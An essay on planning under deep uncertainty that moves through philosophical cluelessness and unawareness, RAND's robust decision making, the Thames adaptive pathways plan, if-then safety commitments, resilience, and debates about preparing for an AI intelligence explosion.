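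The principle of indifference is the rule of giving equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends a limited use of it in response to the worry that people can never tell which of their actions are for the best.

Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people slightly, which delays others they meet, and sooner or later changes the moment at which some couple conceives a child. A different child is born, and that child's whole life is among the effects of helping. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has *n* later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total is typically around √*n* units above or below zero. For 10,000 effects that is about 100 units, far more than the value of one safe crossing. So nobody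 can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

Helping is still reasonable, because people have to decide on the evidence they have. For every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The unforeseeable effects then cancel in expectation, leaving the foreseeable benefit as the reason to help.

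Greaves thinks this reply fails in what she calls complex cases, where people have some reason to think the long-run effects favour one action, some reason to think they favour the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, giving out bednets saves children from malaria, but it also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

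People planning for AI often can't tell whether a policy would reduce the total risk or increase it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions proposals to combine the development of advanced AI in a single project. That would reduce the pressure on rival companies to neglect safety, but it could give a few people too much power. Suppose the project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 4 percentage points and raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by 1 to 8 points. If the two disasters are equally bad, the project could reduce the total risk by as much as 3 points or increase it by as much as 4.

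A planner could settle on one number within that range. At 3.5 points the project is worth having, and at 4.5 it isn't, but the evidence doesn't favour either figure. Greaves explores keeping the whole range instead. On the most permissive rule she considers, an action is acceptable unless some other action is better according to every probability in the range. Both choices are acceptable here, so the rule doesn't help the planner choose. She allows that settling on one number may be the correct approach.

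### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

In Greaves's complex cases, people at least know what they are unsure about. Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities, and so assigning them no probability. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson wrote a short book about it, *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). They start from the puzzle that a new possibility always takes people by surprise, yet people do seem to learn when they are likely to have overlooked something.

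One way to allow for this is to reserve some probability for "something else". People must then decide how to revise their beliefs when they discover what it is. Suppose a pension trustee gives slow growth 60 percent and fast growth 40 percent, then realises that machines might replace most workers and gives that 20 percent. A rule from economics, which Steele and Stefánsson reject as a general requirement, keeps the old possibilities in the same proportion, so they become 48 and 32 percent. But whatever made the trustee think of machines replacing workers may also be evidence that machines will make the remaining workers more productive, in which case fast growth should become more likely relative to slow growth.

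The value of an unknown possibility is harder to estimate than its probability. Knowing there is a 20 percent chance of something unforeseen doesn't help a planner choose between two policies unless they have some idea which policy would do better if it happened.

DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, builds a much more sweeping argument on this. It concerns people who want to do what is best for everyone, counting every consequence however distant:

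1. To be justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds, such people must expect that a far better reasoner with the same evidence would judge its total consequences to be better.
2. They can't say what such a reasoner would conclude if their own understanding of the consequences is too coarse.
3. Their understanding is that coarse, because the consequences extend across the whole universe and many have never occurred to anyone.

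These people therefore have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. The argument attracted enough interest that the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026 to collect objections to it.

One might object that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, as in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that they are unlikely to balance exactly, because each newly discovered effect is evidence about those still undiscovered. A reader replied that people could then use this evidence to correct their estimates. DiGiovanni responded that the evidence points in several directions and there is no clear way to combine it.

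*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* raises a more serious difficulty. Examples can show that a question is hard, but the argument for cluelessness depends on the much stronger claim that nobody could reach a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni considers people's understanding too coarse when their choice would change with arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details. That is a sensible test, but planners would have to apply it to one decision at a time. The single AI project seems to fail it. A law against using AI to design new diseases seems much more likely to pass the test, though DiGiovanni could point to distant effects that nobody has considered.

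*A case for ignoring unawareness* sets out a pragmatic reply, which is to act as if the argument were wrong, since people have nothing to lose if it is right. DiGiovanni points out that even if the argument is right, people would still have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. Suppose that, on someone's best estimate, lying to the public would make a catastrophe slightly less likely. They might lie if they trusted the estimate, but if they thought such estimates worthless, they would still have honesty as a reason not to.

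Most planners have narrower goals than maximising the good of the universe. A pension trustee, for example, has to pay particular people for particular decades, so fewer consequences matter and they are closer. These planners still face unawareness, but they can study it. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered overlooked considerations and in fields where they rarely have, to see which methods still work as surprises become more frequent.

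### Robust decision making

Engineers and policy analysts have worked on a more practical version of the problem, which they call deep uncertainty. This is a situation in which planners cannot agree on a model or on the probabilities of outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research institute RAND, proposed a method for it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Their approach, robust decision making, looks for a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures, instead of the best plan for the likeliest one. It works roughly as follows:

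1. The planners list what they can do, what they can't control, how the two are connected, and what would count as success.
2. A computer works out how each plan would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, which differ in the things the planners can't control. The planners don't assign probabilities to these futures.
3. The planners look for what the futures in which a plan does badly have in common.
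4. They change the plan to deal with those weaknesses, or add new plans, and run the analysis again.
5. They compare the remaining plans and decide which weaknesses they can live with.

Lempert and his colleague David Groves used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's existing plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the climate became much drier, the supply of imported water shrank, and less rain soaked into the ground. This finding was more useful to the agency than a rainfall forecast would have been, because managers could watch for those conditions and prepare for them.

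Regret is a common measure of how well a plan holds up. It is the difference between what the plan achieves in a given world and what the best available plan would have achieved there. The table gives invented payoffs for three plans, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Largest regret, worlds 1–3 | World 4 | Largest regret, worlds 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 2 (6) | 0 (3) | 6 | 0 (9) | 9 |
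| B | 3 (7) | 8 (0) | 1 (2) | 7 | 9 (0) | 7 |
| C | 7 (3) | 6 (2) | 3 (0) | 3 | 1 (8) | 8 |

If the planners think of only the first three worlds, C is the clear choice. It is the best plan only in world 3, but it is never more than 3 points behind the best plan. B looks the worst, with a regret of 7 in world 1. Then somebody thinks of world 4, in which B scores 9 and C scores 1. The largest regret from choosing C rises from 3 to 8, while B's stays at 7, so B becomes the best choice even though nothing about the first three worlds has changed.

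Regret does not depend on probability, so world 4 changes the ranking however unlikely it is. Planners therefore often finish by asking how likely a bad case would have to be to change their decision. If the first three worlds are equally likely, B has a higher average payoff than C only when the chance of world 4 is above one in seven. It is much easier to judge whether a strange possibility is more or less likely than that than to give its exact probability.

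Planners can test a plan against a possible future only after someone has thought of that future. A computer can vary a model's inputs thousands of times, but it can't vary something the model leaves out. The Social Security trustees' three runs, for example, all leave out the possibility of machines replacing most workers. Running several rival models helps, as does inviting critics to look for futures in which the preferred plan would fail, but nobody can check that the resulting list of futures is complete.

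Any list of possible futures made now is probably incomplete. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine fitting all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Even if forecasters in 1925 had tried hard, they could not have come close to foreseeing many of the major challenges. A plan that can change as people learn more therefore has an advantage over one that only does well in every future on the list.

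### Plans that change course

London has such a plan for its flood defences. The sea will eventually rise too high for the Thames Barrier, but nobody knows when. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for the estuary therefore sets out several sequences of measures rather than relying on one forecast. Together, these could deal with a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The first measures are common to every sequence, such as maintaining the existing walls and keeping land free for later defences. The agency expects to decide on the barrier's future around 2040 and to have any replacement working by 2070.

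Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. It uses signposts, which are quantities that the planners monitor, and triggers, which are the levels at which they have agreed to act. On the Thames, the signposts include sea level and the condition of the defences. Planners don't need to know the date at which the present defences will fail, but they do need to meet one condition:

warning time > response time

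Warning time runs from when people recognise that a signpost has reached its trigger until the present plan stops working, so it excludes any delay in detecting the change. Response time covers making a decision and carrying it out.

Suppose the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to approve and build. The trigger for starting work must be at least 24 centimetres below the level at which the old barrier fails. If the rise speeds up to 16 millimetres a year just after the trigger is reached, the sea will rise those 24 centimetres in 15 years, and the new barrier will be finished 15 years after the old one fails.

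The condition is much harder to meet when the signpost grows exponentially. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Suppose a government must be ready when that length reaches 250 hours, which is close to Jurkovic's estimate of what a superhuman coder would need.

| Time needed to respond | Task length at which the response must begin |
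|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 hours |
| 2 years | 2.5 hours |
| 3 years | 15 minutes |
| 5 years | 9 seconds |

A government that needed three years would have had to start in March 2025, when AI systems could reliably do tasks that take a person 15 minutes. One that needed five years would have had to start when AI could do only tasks that take a person nine seconds, and few people would have seen that as a sign of danger.

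Faster change gives institutions less warning but doesn't make them respond any faster. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a sign that now gives five years' notice would give six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many institutions follow fixed schedules. For example, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

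Planners can increase the margin by setting the trigger earlier, but they will then act on more false alarms. They can also slow the change, though usually only if rivals agree to do the same. The remaining option is to complete as much of the response as possible before the trigger, leaving only the last steps for afterward.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take certain measures if a stated condition is met. It speeds up the response because people debate what to do beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such promises require little until the condition is met, apart from designing and running the tests. They suggest agreeing now on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50 percent of the work of machine-learning researchers. They also suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would apply once the space economy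 reached 1 percent of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year, it would overtake Earth's in less than seven years, leaving little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks built on commitments of this kind. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold. Anthropic also has plans for the point at which AI doubles its pace of progress. These plans include making its models harder to steal, which takes a long time, so the company has to start well before it reaches the threshold.

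The companies that make these promises can also weaken them. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if its competitors carried on. Since a 2025 revision, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both positions make sense for a single company, but they make the promises weakest in a close race, when there is also the least time to come up with another plan.

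The conditions can also miss a danger entirely. Maynard finds in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* that developers are surprisingly diligent in mapping the risks of their systems, but the frameworks prioritize different risks. A threshold for biological weapons does not protect against a danger nobody has listed, just as the regret table did not account for world 4.

Governments face the same problem. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public policy cannot rest on one forecast of progress to 2030. It recommends regular revision, better public reporting of incidents, and controls that depend on stated conditions. Incident reports are especially useful because they can reveal kinds of harm that no one thought to test for, but they only help if the first incidents are small enough to learn from.

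### Preparing for harm from any source

A hospital with its own generator can keep working through a power cut whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or something its managers have never imagined. Resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, requires much less foresight than preventing each kind of damage separately.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and want to make it central. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations can change will limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will. Because they expect very capable models to be widely available, they doubt that society can rely on making each model safe or keeping models out of the wrong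 hands.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One believes that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, a view they find among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics. The other group treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are the bottleneck, then ask how regulators could make them faster without making them less safe.

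They take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously and have tested for it. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on messier ones. This is evidence against an intelligence explosion now, but we can infer little from it about how long the gap will last.

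Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, like electricity. They also accepted that their own foresight was limited, comparing the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about preparing for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

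Resilience suits a planner who doesn't know what is coming, but it still relies on assumptions. Planners must decide which parts of society to protect, and a hospital generator wouldn't help against a military coup by machines. More importantly, people must survive the disaster with enough power left to repair the damage and learn from it. They couldn't do so after extinction, or after a regime had made its control permanent. If a substantial part of the risk comes from such outcomes, society also needs prevention, which requires some idea of what to prevent.

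### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing for an intelligence explosion. They put the chance of one by 2100 above 50 percent, and see a real possibility that it starts in the next ten years. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The challenges they expect include new weapons, attempts to seize power and disputes over the rights of digital minds.

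MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some tasks can wait until people have a superintelligence that shares their aims and can do the work for them. There is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs, for example, if AI will soon do it far better. But some dangers could arrive before such help does. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. Some opportunities also disappear early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives who take office before the explosion may still be in office when it happens.

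Their most interesting example is an agreement that works because nobody can foresee the outcome. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything afterwards. It could instead accept a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources. The average share is the same, but the guarantee is better if each additional share matters less than the one before. If the value of a share is its square root, the guaranteed 20 percent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. A rival with an 80 percent chance of winning would also prefer a guaranteed 80 percent, which is worth about 0.89, compared with 0.8 for the gamble. Both should therefore sign if each can trust the other to keep its word, but that trust is hard to establish because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

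Some of their other ideas depend heavily on the explosion being real. They suggest that starting it earlier might help, by spreading the change over more years and making its peak less abrupt. This could be good advice if an explosion is coming anyway, but if it would otherwise have been decades away, people would lose most of their time to prepare. A planner who is unsure about the explosion should be far more cautious about this idea than about training civil servants to use AI, which is useful either way.

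MacAskill and Moorhouse give general advice close to that of Kapoor and colleagues. Both groups consider alignment only one part of what society needs, and both want better evidence of how much AI contributes to AI research. Both also want institutions to work faster, one through better drug testing and the other through quicker government hiring and adoption of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, which would make society more resilient to a pandemic of any origin. A government could adopt all of these measures without deciding which group is right about the pace of change.

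They draw different conclusions from the slowness of institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think it limits how quickly AI can transform society, which leaves time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that technology will advance anyway and leave people to make dangerous decisions too quickly. Which effect is stronger probably varies by field. For example, a new drug may have to wait for clinical trials, while the makers of a new weapon may be willing to use it untested.

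The disagreement matters most for measures that have a deadline. A government that expects gradual change can improve its hospitals and hiring now, and do more later if AI advances faster than expected. It can't postpone an agreement to share power, because its rivals will sign only while each of them could still lose.
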